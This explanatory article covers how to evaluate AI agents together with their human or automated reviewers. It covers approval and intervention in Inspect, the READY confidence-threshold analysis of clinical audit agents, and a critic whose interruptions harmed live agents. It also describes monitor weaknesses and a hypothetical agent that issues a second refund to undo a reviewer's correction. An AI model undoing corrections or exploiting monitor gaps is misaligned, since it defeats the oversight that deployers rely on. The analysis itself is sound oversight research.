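# Evaluating human oversight of AI agents with the reviewer in the loop

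## What it means to evaluate an agent together with its reviewer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database search, an e-mail program or a payment system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software built around such models, reports that most production systems have points at which a person can inspect, correct or stop the agent. An oversight policy is the rule for when the agent's work is reviewed, and the reviewer is the person, model or program that judges it.

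Most tests of agents measure how often the agent succeeds without a reviewer, which does not settle whether anyone should deploy it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, gives the example of an agent that is right on 80% of cases. Whether it is fit for use depends on whether somebody can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and on how much the checking costs. Evaluations should therefore test the agent and the reviewer together, under a stated policy. This is fairly easy when the reviewer sees only finished work, but much harder when the reviewer steps in halfway, because that changes what the agent does next.

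### The oversight loop

An agent might, for example, handle refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that an £80 order came twelve days late and asks for compensation. The agent can look up orders, search the shop's policy documents, issue refunds and send e-mails. A run is one execution of the agent on this request, and the run's trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results.

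When the agent proposes an action, such as a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount, the oversight policy is applied before the tool runs. It takes as input the history so far: the customer's message, the earlier tool calls and their results, and the proposed call. It outputs a decision to let the agent proceed or to involve the reviewer. The policy "a clerk checks every refund above £20" needs only the proposed call, while "a clerk checks any refund on an order that already has one" also needs the earlier history. Chatrath and colleagues write the general form as π(o_t | h_t), the probability that policy π makes decision o_t when the history at decision point t is h_t.

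A clerk who looks at the refund may approve it, change the amount, reject it with a reason or escalate it to someone with more authority. The environment then returns either a confirmation that the payment system has paid out or a notice that the clerk refused the call. This response is added to the history, and the loop starts again when the agent proposes its next action. The software logs proposals, decisions and results throughout, because without that log nobody could later tell whether the agent got a refund right or the clerk corrected it.

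Designers place the reviewer at different points in this loop. Zhou and colleagues describe approval before each consequential action, review of results after the agent has acted, and triggers that halt an otherwise free agent when it touches sensitive data, attempts something irreversible or has low confidence. The reviewer can also be an agent. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a setting that sends approval requests to a separate reviewer agent, which returns a decision and a rationale. After a denial, the main agent has instructions to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

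### Approval and intervention in Inspect

Inspect is evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It runs agents on sets of test cases and scores the results, and it has two ways to include a reviewer in the run.

Approval applies to individual tool calls. UK AISI's guide *Tool Approval* describes an approver as a function that receives the model's message, the proposed call, a readable version of the call, and the conversation history. It returns one of five decisions: approve, modify, reject, escalate to the next approver in the chain, or terminate the run. A policy file lists approvers in order and matches each to tools by name or by the values of their arguments. For the refund agent, a short file could assign the refund tool to a human approver and everything else to an automatic one. Inspect rejects any call that no approver covers.

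Inspect's term "approval policy" is narrower than "oversight policy". UK AISI's programmers' reference, *inspect_ai.approval*, defines an approval policy as a mapping from approvers to tools. A rule that depends on earlier events in the run, such as whether an order has already been refunded, must be written into a custom approver, which can read the history. Chatrath and colleagues, who built their framework on Inspect, therefore treat Inspect's mechanisms as parts for building a policy.

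Interpreting a result requires knowing how the software lets a reviewer correct a call. The built-in human approver gives the operator no way to modify one. A clerk who sees £24 where £10 is right can only terminate the run or reject the refund, and after a rejection the agent learns of it and tries something else. A custom approver can return the corrected call directly, with new arguments but the same tool, and the log then keeps both the call the model proposed and the one that ran. Both methods count as "correcting the refund", but they put different things into the agent's history and may well lead to different next steps.

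The same reviewer applying the same rule could produce different trajectories depending on how the agent connects to Inspect. Some agents come from other frameworks and run their own tool loop through a bridge. For these, one rejection discards every tool call in the same response, and three rejected responses in a row end the run. When an agent runs natively, Inspect handles each call separately. For a bridged agent, a logged approval shows only that the call was permitted, since Inspect does not execute the call itself, and the log omits the automatic approver's decisions.

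The other mechanism is intervention, the subject of UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*. An operator attaches to a running agent from a second terminal, watches it work and types messages, which reach the agent at the start of its next turn. The operator can also interrupt the agent in the middle of a tool call, or cancel the run and choose whether to score it. An agent with a question tool can also ask the operator for information. Inspect labels the operator's messages in the transcript and logs interruptions as separate events. Custom agents need a small change to their loop to support all of this. Without it, the operator can watch the agent and cancel the run but cannot redirect the agent.

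### Reliability and cost under a policy

Chatrath and colleagues give the notation that the rest of the subject needs. Let m be the agent, x one case, E the environment with its tools and data, and π the oversight policy. A run is then

Z^π = Execute(m, x, E; π),

and the policy appears inside the brackets because it helps to produce the trajectory. An evaluator turns the trajectory into measurements, and a criterion fixed in advance turns the measurements into a success indicator u^π(x), which is 1 or 0. For the refund agent, u could be 1 when the right sum has gone out, the customer has received a correct e-mail and nothing else has changed.

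Reliability is the expected value of that indicator, and operating cost is the expected value of K, the cost of a run:

R(π) = E[u^π(x)]

C(π) = E[K(Z^π)] = C_agent(π) + C_human(π)

The expectation is an average over the cases the shop will meet and over the randomness in what the agent, customer and reviewer do. Both parts of the cost depend on the policy, since an intervention takes up the reviewer's time and can also lengthen or shorten the agent's run. The framework then searches for the policy with the lowest C(π) among those whose R(π) reaches a target, and tests the chosen policy on cases not used to choose it.

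If π₀ is the policy of never intervening, the policy gain R(π) − R(π₀) is the amount of success that oversight adds, and it can be negative.

### Policies that leave the run alone and policies that change it

Suppose the shop holds every refund and e-mail in a queue until the agent has finished, and a clerk then either accepts the whole piece of work or takes it over. The rule that decides which cases the clerk sees cannot affect what the agent does, because the agent has already finished. Chatrath and colleagues call this kind of oversight trajectory-invariant. The shop can run the agent once on a thousand cases, save the runs and test any number of rules on them. It must also measure or assume how often the clerk gets the escalated cases right. Their experiment, on audits of patient records, uses this kind of oversight.

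If the clerk can reject or change a refund while the agent is still working, the policy is trajectory-dependent, meaning that a different policy leads to different later steps. Each candidate policy therefore has to run with the agent, or in a suitable simulation of the agent, the clerk and the customer.

A reviewer can affect the agent's run if the reviewer's decision can reach the agent, or anything the agent will later see, while it still has steps to take. Whether the review comes before or after an action does not settle this. What Zhou and colleagues call review after execution includes both a clerk who checks finished work before the shop commits it, who cannot affect the run, and a clerk who checks each result before the agent continues, who can.

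Chatrath and colleagues (September 2026) call trajectory-dependent evaluation "policy-in-the-loop". They define the problem and show that R(π) and C(π) apply to it unchanged, but leave large-scale empirical validation of such policies to future work. They therefore do not measure what happens when a reviewer steps in mid-run.

### A refund corrected at step 3

A small example with made-up figures shows why saved runs are not enough here. Its traps come from *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which simulates the back office of an online retailer. The agent must tell the current compensation policy from an outdated one and deduct earlier refunds.

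The shop's current policy is to refund 20% of the price for a delay of more than a week. An old document, still in the same folder, lists 30%. The customer has already received £6 for this delay. The correct refund is therefore £10, which is 20% of the £80 price (£16) minus the £6 already refunded.

| Step | Saved run, no reviewer | Same case, reviewer corrects step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up the order: £80, twelve days late, £6 already refunded | The same |
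| 2 | Agent opens the old policy and reads 30% | The same |
| 3 | Agent refunds £24 | Agent proposes £24, reviewer changes it to £10 |
| 4 | Agent e-mails the customer that £24 is on its way | Unknown |
| 5 | Agent declares the task complete | Unknown |

Keeping steps 4 and 5 and swapping in the corrected refund produces a sequence that no agent generated, in which the customer receives £10 and an e-mail promising £24. The agent wrote that e-mail after the payment system had confirmed £24. After a confirmation of £10, it might write a correct e-mail, and the run would succeed. It might still promise £24, because that figure and the 30% rule remain in its history. Or it might issue a second refund of £14 to make up the amount it believes the customer is owed. That would undo the correction and give the reviewer a new decision that isn't in the saved run. The customer may also behave differently,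 for instance by replying to an e-mail that doesn't exist in the saved run.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) state in *Knowing When to Intervene* that an intervention can change later states, actions and opportunities to intervene, and that researchers cannot identify its effect from observed trajectories alone.

The gap is large enough to reverse a decision. Say the shop has a hundred saved runs, each with one refund, and the agent got 80 right. A reviewer now checks every refund and corrects all 20 wrong ones. If the agent finishes properly after each correction, R(π) is 1.00. If it does so in only 5 of the 20, R(π) is 0.85. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 10 refunds that were right, and the agent recovers from none of these changes, R(π) drops to 0.75, which is worse than having no reviewer. The same hundred saved runs are consistent with all three outcomes. In *The Intervention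 Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), one model's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when a failure predictor that had scored very well on recorded data was allowed to interrupt it.

Cost has the same problem. Suppose a review costs £1.50 and the reviewer rejects wrong refunds rather than rewriting them. The saved runs show that the first round takes 100 reviews, which cost £150. But each rejected refund leads to some number of new proposals, which also need review. If 20 refunds are rejected, the total is £180 with one new proposal each and £240 with three.

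### Four ways of getting evidence

Saved runs are still useful for studying in-run oversight. They show how often a policy would have called the reviewer at least once, and at which step and with what history the first call would have come, because the reviewer would not have changed anything before then. In the example, the shop can learn that its rule would have caught the £24, but not whether catching it would have helped.

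The most direct remedy is a full live run, in which the evaluator runs the agent on the same cases with and without the policy and compares the success rates, as Vasudev and colleagues did. This measures the policy gain itself but requires new runs for every policy. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, a case may fail in one run and succeed in the other by chance, so the comparison needs many cases or repeated runs.

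To measure the effect of the single correction at step 3, an evaluator can rerun the agent from that point. Canale and Soulis restore the exact state before the chosen step, execute a replacement action and let the same agent continue from there several times. They also replay the agent's original action, here the £24 refund, in the same way, so that they don't credit the correction with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The method requires an environment that the evaluator can restore exactly, so it works in a simulated shop but not with a real customer who has already read the e-mail.

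Randomised intervention avoids the rewinding. Sawarni and colleagues randomly send each proposed tool call either to a reviewer or straight to execution. The reviewer may approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information, and the run then continues to its end. Because calls are assigned at random, the difference in final success between comparable groups of reviewed and unreviewed calls estimates the effect of review when later calls are also randomly assigned. The same runs can be used to estimate the gain from policies that nobody has tried, such as reviewing every order cancellation and nothing else, but this requires a statistical model of how the effect of a review varies with what happened earlier in the run.

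## Comparing review rules on saved runs of clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tested their framework, READY, on review done only after the agent has finished. They ran 16 agent systems, each a language model plus the software that operates it, once on each of 750 audits of hospital records, and compared review rules on the 12,000 saved runs. No clinician reviewed the audits that the rules selected. The researchers assumed that a clinician would get 90% of them right, and the results depend heavily on that assumption.

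### The audits

The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that much of the same team built. Clinicians helped write its 25 audit questions, and the team applied each one to 30 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The agent has to work out the patient's normal level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It then has to find out when the scan took place and search the next 48 hours for a value at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's normal level, or at least 1.5 times that level. It has tools for searching the record, running calculations and reading the relevant guidelines.

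The agent returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. In the kidney example, the correct verdict for a patient with no creatinine measurement in the 48 hours is indeterminate for lack of data. A patient on long-term dialysis is medically ambiguous because the usual thresholds don't apply. A correct "indeterminate" counts as a success.

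The team gave three models the full marking rules and used their majority verdicts as reference answers. All three models agreed on 556 cases, they split two to one on 183, and clinicians decided the remaining 11. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the 16 systems tested, which may raise their scores slightly. With no reviewer, the systems matched the reference answers on between 65.3% and 76.1% of the audits.

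### Reliability under a confidence threshold

Each report includes the agent's stated confidence in its verdict, as a percentage, and the main review rule uses only this number. The hospital accepts the verdict if the confidence is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise a clinician takes the case.

Let c(τ) be the share of cases that the hospital accepts without review, which researchers call coverage, and a(τ) the share of those that the agent got right. Let a_h be the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Every case goes one way or the other, so the overall chance of success is the average of the two success rates, weighted by how many cases go each way:

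R(τ) = c(τ)a(τ) + (1 − c(τ))a_h

Strictly, a_h should also depend on τ, because changing the threshold changes which cases go to the clinician. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this but use a constant value of 0.9.

They split the cases at random into two halves of 375, chose each system's threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. For Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, the chosen threshold sent 29.6% of the second half (111 audits) to review and gave R = 0.856. The researchers assumed that 90% of the reviewed audits, or 99.9 of 111, would be correct, which contributes 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.266 to R. The remaining 0.590 comes from measured results on the 264 audits accepted without review, and implies that the agent got 221 of them right, or about 84%.

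The same figures give the policy gain. Let b be the agent's own success rate on the cases that went to review. Without a reviewer, reliability would be c(τ)a(τ) + (1 − c(τ))b, so the gain is

R(τ) − R(π₀) = (1 − c(τ))(a_h − b).

Sonnet 5 on its own got 282 of the 375 cases right. Of these, 221 were among the accepted cases and 61 were among the 111 reviewed ones, so b is about 0.55. The gain is 0.296 × (0.90 − 0.55), or about 10 percentage points. This gain depends entirely on a_h, and would be zero if clinicians also got only 55% of the reviewed cases right.

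### How well stated confidence separates right from wrong

A threshold is only useful if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The confidence scores need to rank cases roughly by their chance of success, but they don't have to match the true probabilities. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out the standard check, the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the most confident answers against the share of answers kept. For example, in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model got 7.3% of 1,218 answers wrong overall, 2.6% of the most confident four-fifths, and none of the most confident 35%.

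The clinical agents did much worse at this. On the half of the data used to choose thresholds, Sonnet 5 got 27.5% of all cases wrong, and 16.3% wrong in the more confident half of those cases. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures are 27.2% and 20.8%.

The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. But a more accurate agent has a lower AURC even if its confidence is uninformative. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct audit has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The 16 systems scored between 0.563 and 0.711, with Sonnet 5 at 0.681 and GPT-5.4 at 0.601. Across the systems, AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12), so ranking agents by accuracy would not help in picking the one whose mistakes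 are easiest to catch.

A hospital also can't assume that a model's confidence is related to its accuracy. In a separate test, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's more confident answers were no more accurate than its less confident ones. DeepSeek-R1 got 85.3% of all items right but only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident in. If a hospital sent only DeepSeek-R1's low-confidence answers for review, the reviewer would see mostly correct answers and many wrong ones would get through.

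### Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4

READY's main example compares two systems with almost the same accuracy on the half used for choosing thresholds, 72.5% for Sonnet 5 and 72.8% for GPT-5.4. With a target reliability of 76%, the method sent 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases to review and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. The same backward calculation as before gives an accuracy of about 78% on GPT-5.4's accepted cases and 84% on Sonnet 5's, even though the hospital accepted fewer of GPT-5.4's cases. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference in review rates to Sonnet 5's better-ordered confidence.

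The cost per case is C(τ) = k_m + k_h(1 − c(τ)), where k_m is the cost of running the agent on a case and k_h is the cost of a review. In the benchmark paper, Chatrath and colleagues give average run costs of $0.92 for Sonnet 5 and $0.73 for GPT-5.4. With the review shares above, Sonnet 5 costs less overall if a review costs more than about $2, as a clinician's review surely does.

Both systems qualified at the 76% target, so the example doesn't show the "opposite deployment verdicts" that Xue, Chatrath and Zhu describe in *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's announcement of the framework. The benchmark scores, which they present as identical, were close only on the first half of the data. On the second half, Sonnet 5 got about 75% right and GPT-5.4 about 69%, and over all 750 cases they are 2.8 points apart. A hospital looking at the full benchmark would therefore already have preferred Sonnet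 5, though the difference in scores doesn't explain the gap in review, because the researchers set both thresholds on the first half.

A comparison at one target can also mislead because the rule can only place a threshold between confidence values that the agent states. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, two open-weight models, had the same accuracy on the first half (66.4%), and Qwen had the better AUROC. Yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. The nearest threshold available for Qwen gave a reliability of 0.874, above the target of 0.76. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

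Testing a different kind of rule on saved runs takes just as little effort. The researchers tried one that sends every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician, however confident the agent is, and applies the threshold only to "yes" and "no". They expected it to waste reviews, since an indeterminate verdict can be correct. But averaged over all systems and targets, it sent 48.9% of cases to review, against 53.0% for the confidence rule. On the second half of the data, indeterminate verdicts were right 49% of the time and definite ones 76%, so the type of verdict helped predict whether it was right. A rule that made fuller use of both verdict type and confidence might do better than either rule, and anyone with the saved runs could test this.

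### Choosing a rule on one half and testing it on the other

For a target reliability Y, the method searches for the threshold that requires the least review while keeping estimated reliability on the first 375 cases at or above Y + 0.05. The extra 0.05 allows for selection bias. When someone tries many thresholds on one sample and keeps the one that just reaches the target, part of its apparent reliability is usually luck, so it tends to miss the target on new cases.

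The researchers then freeze the threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases. They use a lower confidence bound to decide whether the rule qualifies, because an estimate above the target could be luck. For Sonnet 5, 221 of 264 accepted cases were right, and the exact 95% lower bound on the true success rate is about 79.5%. If the true rate were any lower, a result at least this good would occur less than 5% of the time. Putting that bound into the formula gives 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.826, which is above the target of 0.76, so the rule qualifies. The calculation treats the assumed a_h of 0.9 as exact.

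Chatrath and colleagues did this for 31 targets and 16 systems, 496 policies in all. Without the margin, 46% of the policies qualified, and with it 95% did. The 95% is somewhat inflated because it includes policies that send every case to a clinician, which pass automatically at any target up to 0.90. The margin also leads to extra reviews. For the 76% target, the cautious procedure chose a threshold that sent 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases to review, but one that sent only 12.0% would also have passed, with a lower bound of 0.783 on the second half. The researchers could learn this only by looking at the second half, which rightly isn't used to choose a threshold.

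A fixed margin of 0.05 is a rule of thumb. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a more formal alternative, which tests many candidate rules at once, corrects for the number of tests and keeps only those that pass. The probability that the selected rule meets the quality standard is at least as high as a level set in advance. If no candidate passes, all the work goes to people.

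READY's calculation also differs slightly from its stated method. The method section requires the bound to allow for chance variation in the share of cases that go to review, but the calculation treats that share as fixed. This hardly matters for Sonnet 5, because accepted and reviewed cases have similar success rates (84% and 90%), so moving a few cases between the groups barely changes the total.

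The test can support a claim about new patients but only for the same 25 questions, because a random split puts every question in both halves. In the benchmark study, Chatrath and colleagues found that the questions varied widely in difficulty, with average accuracy across the systems at 91.7% on the easiest and 37.1% on the hardest. They also chose patients to include many indeterminate cases, and they caution against treating the mix as representative of what a hospital would see. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the procedure on its own audits.

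### Why GLM-5.2 failed and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was the only system that failed to qualify at the 76% target. It was among the most accurate on the first half of the data, at 75.7%, so the method set a lenient threshold that sent only 10.9% of the second half to review. Its unaided accuracy on the second half dropped to about 71.5%. The estimated reliability was 0.762, barely over the target, but the lower bound was 0.725. Even perfect clinicians would have reviewed too few cases to lift the bound to the target, raising it by only 0.109 × 0.1, to about 0.736. A margin of 0.075 would have produced a qualifying rule that sent 32.0% of cases to review.

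Gemini 3.1 Pro has the opposite problem. Its stated confidence took only five different values on the first half, which left few possible thresholds. The only one that reached the required 0.81 sends everything to a clinician, which scores 0.90 by assumption. This rule technically qualified, with an estimated reliability and lower bound of 0.900, but the hospital would accept none of the agent's verdicts. Chatrath and colleagues mark it as not a deployment. The method only narrowly missed a usable threshold, however. For a lower target of 71%, it chose a threshold with 33.6% review, which had a lower bound of 0.808 on the second half, enough to meet a 76% target too.

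### The assumed reviewer

R is a weighted average of a(τ) and a_h, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The agents' success on accepted cases stayed below the reviewer's assumed score of 0.90 at every coverage in the data, so no policy could do better than 0.90. Xue and colleagues report this ceiling as a finding, along with the observation that a target of about 85% pushes every system to full human review. Both follow largely from the settings, since the reviewer's assumed score sets the ceiling and the target of 0.85 plus the margin of 0.05 equals that score.

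Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other values of a_h to see how much the assumption matters. The first two columns of results are for the 76% target, and the last column is the average over all systems and targets.

| Assumed a_h | Sonnet 5, share reviewed | GPT-5.4, share reviewed | Average share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 0.85 | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
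| 0.90 | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 0.95 | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.00 | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 almost disappears with perfect reviewers and grows to 27 points with reviewers who are right 80% of the time. The well-known ten-point gap therefore depends on the behavior of a clinician whom nobody observed, as well as on the two agents.

The gap also depends on what counts as success. A stricter definition requires the agent to reach the right verdict without a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. Under that definition, the review shares are 41.6% and 46.9%. Chatrath and colleagues write that this makes both systems undeployable, but both still qualify for deployment in their per-system results.

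The guess of 0.9 looks optimistic for the cases that reach a reviewer. The nearest evidence is a check on the reference answers, in which clinicians gave their own verdicts on a sample of cases. In the benchmark paper, Chatrath and colleagues report that clinicians matched the reference on 64 of 70 cases (91%). They matched it on all 46 cases where the three models had agreed, but on only 18 of 24 (75%) where the models had split. Two clinicians who judged the same cases agreed with each other 80% of the time. A review rule picks out cases where the agent is unsure, and the models probably split on these more often than on other cases. The clinicians in this check also had three reports to compare, while a reviewer in a hospital would have one.

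READY has a useful way of stating the dependence. The break-even value of a_h is the lowest reviewer success rate at which a frozen policy still qualifies. Writing p for the lower bound on the agent's success among accepted cases, setting the overall bound equal to the target gives

a_h^min = (Y − c·p) / (1 − c).

The break-even accuracy for Sonnet 5 is 0.677, so its policy still passes if clinicians get nearly a third of the reviewed cases wrong. The break-even accuracy is 0.805 for GPT-5.4 and 0.890 for GPT-5.6-Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. If clinicians' true accuracy were 0.75, as it was on the cases where the models disagreed, only five of the fifteen qualifying policies would still pass. A hospital could measure its clinicians' accuracy on a sample of escalated cases and compare it with the break-even value, allowing for uncertainty in the measurement.

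### When review at the end still changes the runs

Even when review happens at the end of a run, ordinary circumstances can make the saved runs invalid for some thresholds.

Saved runs may not show how an agent would behave if it knew about the review. The 16 systems did their audits with no review rule in force. If a hospital's instructions mention that verdicts below 80% confidence go to a clinician, the agent may state different confidences, or search the record less thoroughly because someone else will check. Training the agent on which of its cases went to review could have the same effect. The threshold would then affect the confidences it is applied to, so each threshold would need its own runs.

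Feedback given after one audit can also affect later ones. Suppose a clinician finds that the agent used the wrong baseline creatinine and adds a note to the instructions the agent reads before every audit. The next kidney audit may then go differently. The clinician would add that note only if the first case fell below the threshold, so to compare thresholds, an evaluator would have to run the whole series under each one.

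Finally, cases may compete for a reviewer's time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that oversight capacity depends on workload and on the evidence available to the reviewer. The agent's saved runs can remain valid unless a backlog causes later audits to start before a clinician has corrected something they rely on. But the outcome of a reviewed case now depends on how many other cases the rule sent for review, so a_h changes with the threshold and more review can lower reliability. At a constant a_h of 0.9, raising Sonnet 5's review share from 29.6% to 41.6% increases its reliability from 0.856 to 0.881. If the extra work reduced a_h to 0.8, reliability would fall to 0.839.

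## A failure predictor that scored well on saved runs and harmed live agents

A program that interrupts an agent halfway can make the agent's work worse, a risk that a review of finished audits doesn't carry. Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail. On saved runs, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, far above the clinical agents' scores. When the researchers let it interrupt three agents as they worked, the agents mostly did worse than they had alone on two of the three benchmarks.

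### The critic and its two interventions

The critic is Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on steps from agent runs. The runs came from the benchmarks HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GAIA, a set of harder assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and using tools. The researchers labeled each step by the final outcome of its run, so a sensible first search counted as an example of failure if the run ended in failure. The test tasks did not appear in the training data.

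In the live experiment, the software intervened when the critic predicted a failure probability above 0.6. Under "rollback", the software undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Under "append", it left the action in place and added a warning that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. The warning did not include a reason. Each run had a limit of 15 actions and three interventions.

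The researchers tried both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled to match observed failure rates more closely. They ran these four settings on agents built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They used 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. They had not trained the critic on ALFWorld.

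### What happened to the agents

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two or three passes through each set of tasks.

| Benchmark and agent | Alone | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Append | Append, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
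| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA in its best setting and 29 in its worst, and at least 30 on GAIA. The other two agents lost much less, and many of their losses were too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The researchers put the smallest reliably detectable loss at 5 points for HotPotQA and 12 for GAIA.

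The largest gain across the four settings, 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, has a p-value of 0.014. But it too is below the 4-point detection limit, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as directional evidence. If the p-value is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, correcting for the four settings would raise it to about 0.056.

Much of MiniMax's loss came from runs that ended without an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of such runs rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. One of Qwen's runs shows how this can happen. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic interrupted, so the agent began a search, which triggered another interruption. The agent eventually ran out of steps without answering.

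Vasudev and colleagues attribute all the harm to cases like this one, where the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps, and they recommend blocking interventions that early. If early interruptions caused all the harm, allowing interventions only after step 5 should have removed it. Qwen still scored 53% under that rule, compared with 57% on its own, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

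### Recoveries, disruptions and the break-even failure rate

Vasudev and colleagues run each task once without the critic and once with it, and sort the N tasks into four groups:

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disruptions) | D |

Three rates follow from the table. The failure rate without the critic is p = (A + C)/N. The recovery rate, r = C/(A + C), is the share of failures that turn into successes. The disruption rate, d = B/(B + D), is the share of successes that turn into failures.

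The agent succeeds on B + D tasks alone and on C + D with the critic, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C = N·p·r and B = N·(1 − p)·d, the policy gain is

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Setting Δ to zero and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate, p* = d/(r + d). The critic helps only if the agent fails more often than this.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, the researchers found a failure rate of p = 0.89, a recovery rate of r = 0.12 and a disruption rate of d = 0.56. Recoveries therefore add 0.89 × 0.12 = 0.107 to the success rate and disruptions subtract 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.062, for a net gain of about 4.5 points. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, just below the observed 89%.

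For a hypothetical agent with the same r and d that fails on only 36% of tasks, the gain from recoveries drops to 0.043 and the loss from disruptions rises to 0.358, so the critic lowers the success rate by about 31 points. The critic is as accurate as before, but there are fewer failures to fix and more successes to disrupt.

The formula is an accounting identity, so it always fits the runs used to calculate r and d. Vasudev and colleagues write that their framework correctly predicts the direction of the effect across all the experiments, but they ran a pilot first only on ALFWorld. The counts they publish for HotPotQA and GAIA also disagree with their main results. For GLM they list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, a clear net gain, although no setting improved its success rate on either benchmark. For MiniMax they list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would nearly cancel out.

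### Why the high AUROC did not help

A high AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold for interrupting. In one pass through the HotPotQA questions, Qwen got 42 wrong on its own, but the critic interrupted 78 runs at least three times each. So it repeatedly interrupted Qwen on at least 36 of the 58 questions that Qwen had answered correctly alone. At the threshold the researchers used, the critic classified live runs poorly despite its high score on saved ones.

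Changing the threshold did not solve this. The researchers tried six values from 0.4 to 0.9, and with the best one Qwen succeeded 54% of the time, below the 57% it reached alone. They also interrupted Qwen at random steps, as often as the critic would have. Qwen then succeeded 49% of the time, against 51% with the critic in the same test, so the critic's choice of when to interrupt added little or nothing.

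A critic can also get a high AUROC by identifying hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But it can't distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same task, which is necessary for deciding whether to interrupt the agent.

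In their data, over 99.9% of the comparisons that make up the AUROC are between runs of different tasks or by different models. Early in a run, existing monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at telling good runs from bad ones when the task and model were the same. Stopping runs early began to help when this score reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

Shi and Assunção (2026) found much the same in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, another study of coding agents. A score based only on how often other models failed a task reached 0.92, while predictors based on the run itself reached about 0.62 and added no measurable predictive value beyond the task and the model. Vasudev and colleagues don't report an AUROC within tasks, so their paper doesn't show how much of the 0.94 comes from task difficulty.

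Even a critic that recognises bad runs may be useless if the intervention can't rescue them. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show this for monitors that restart the agent from scratch. Their figures correspond to a case in which half of all runs fail and the monitor flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes, which makes it 90% accurate. If restarted runs never succeed, the monitor lowers the success rate by 5 points, because it discards one good run in ten. If they succeed 80% of the time, the same monitor raises the success rate by 35 points.

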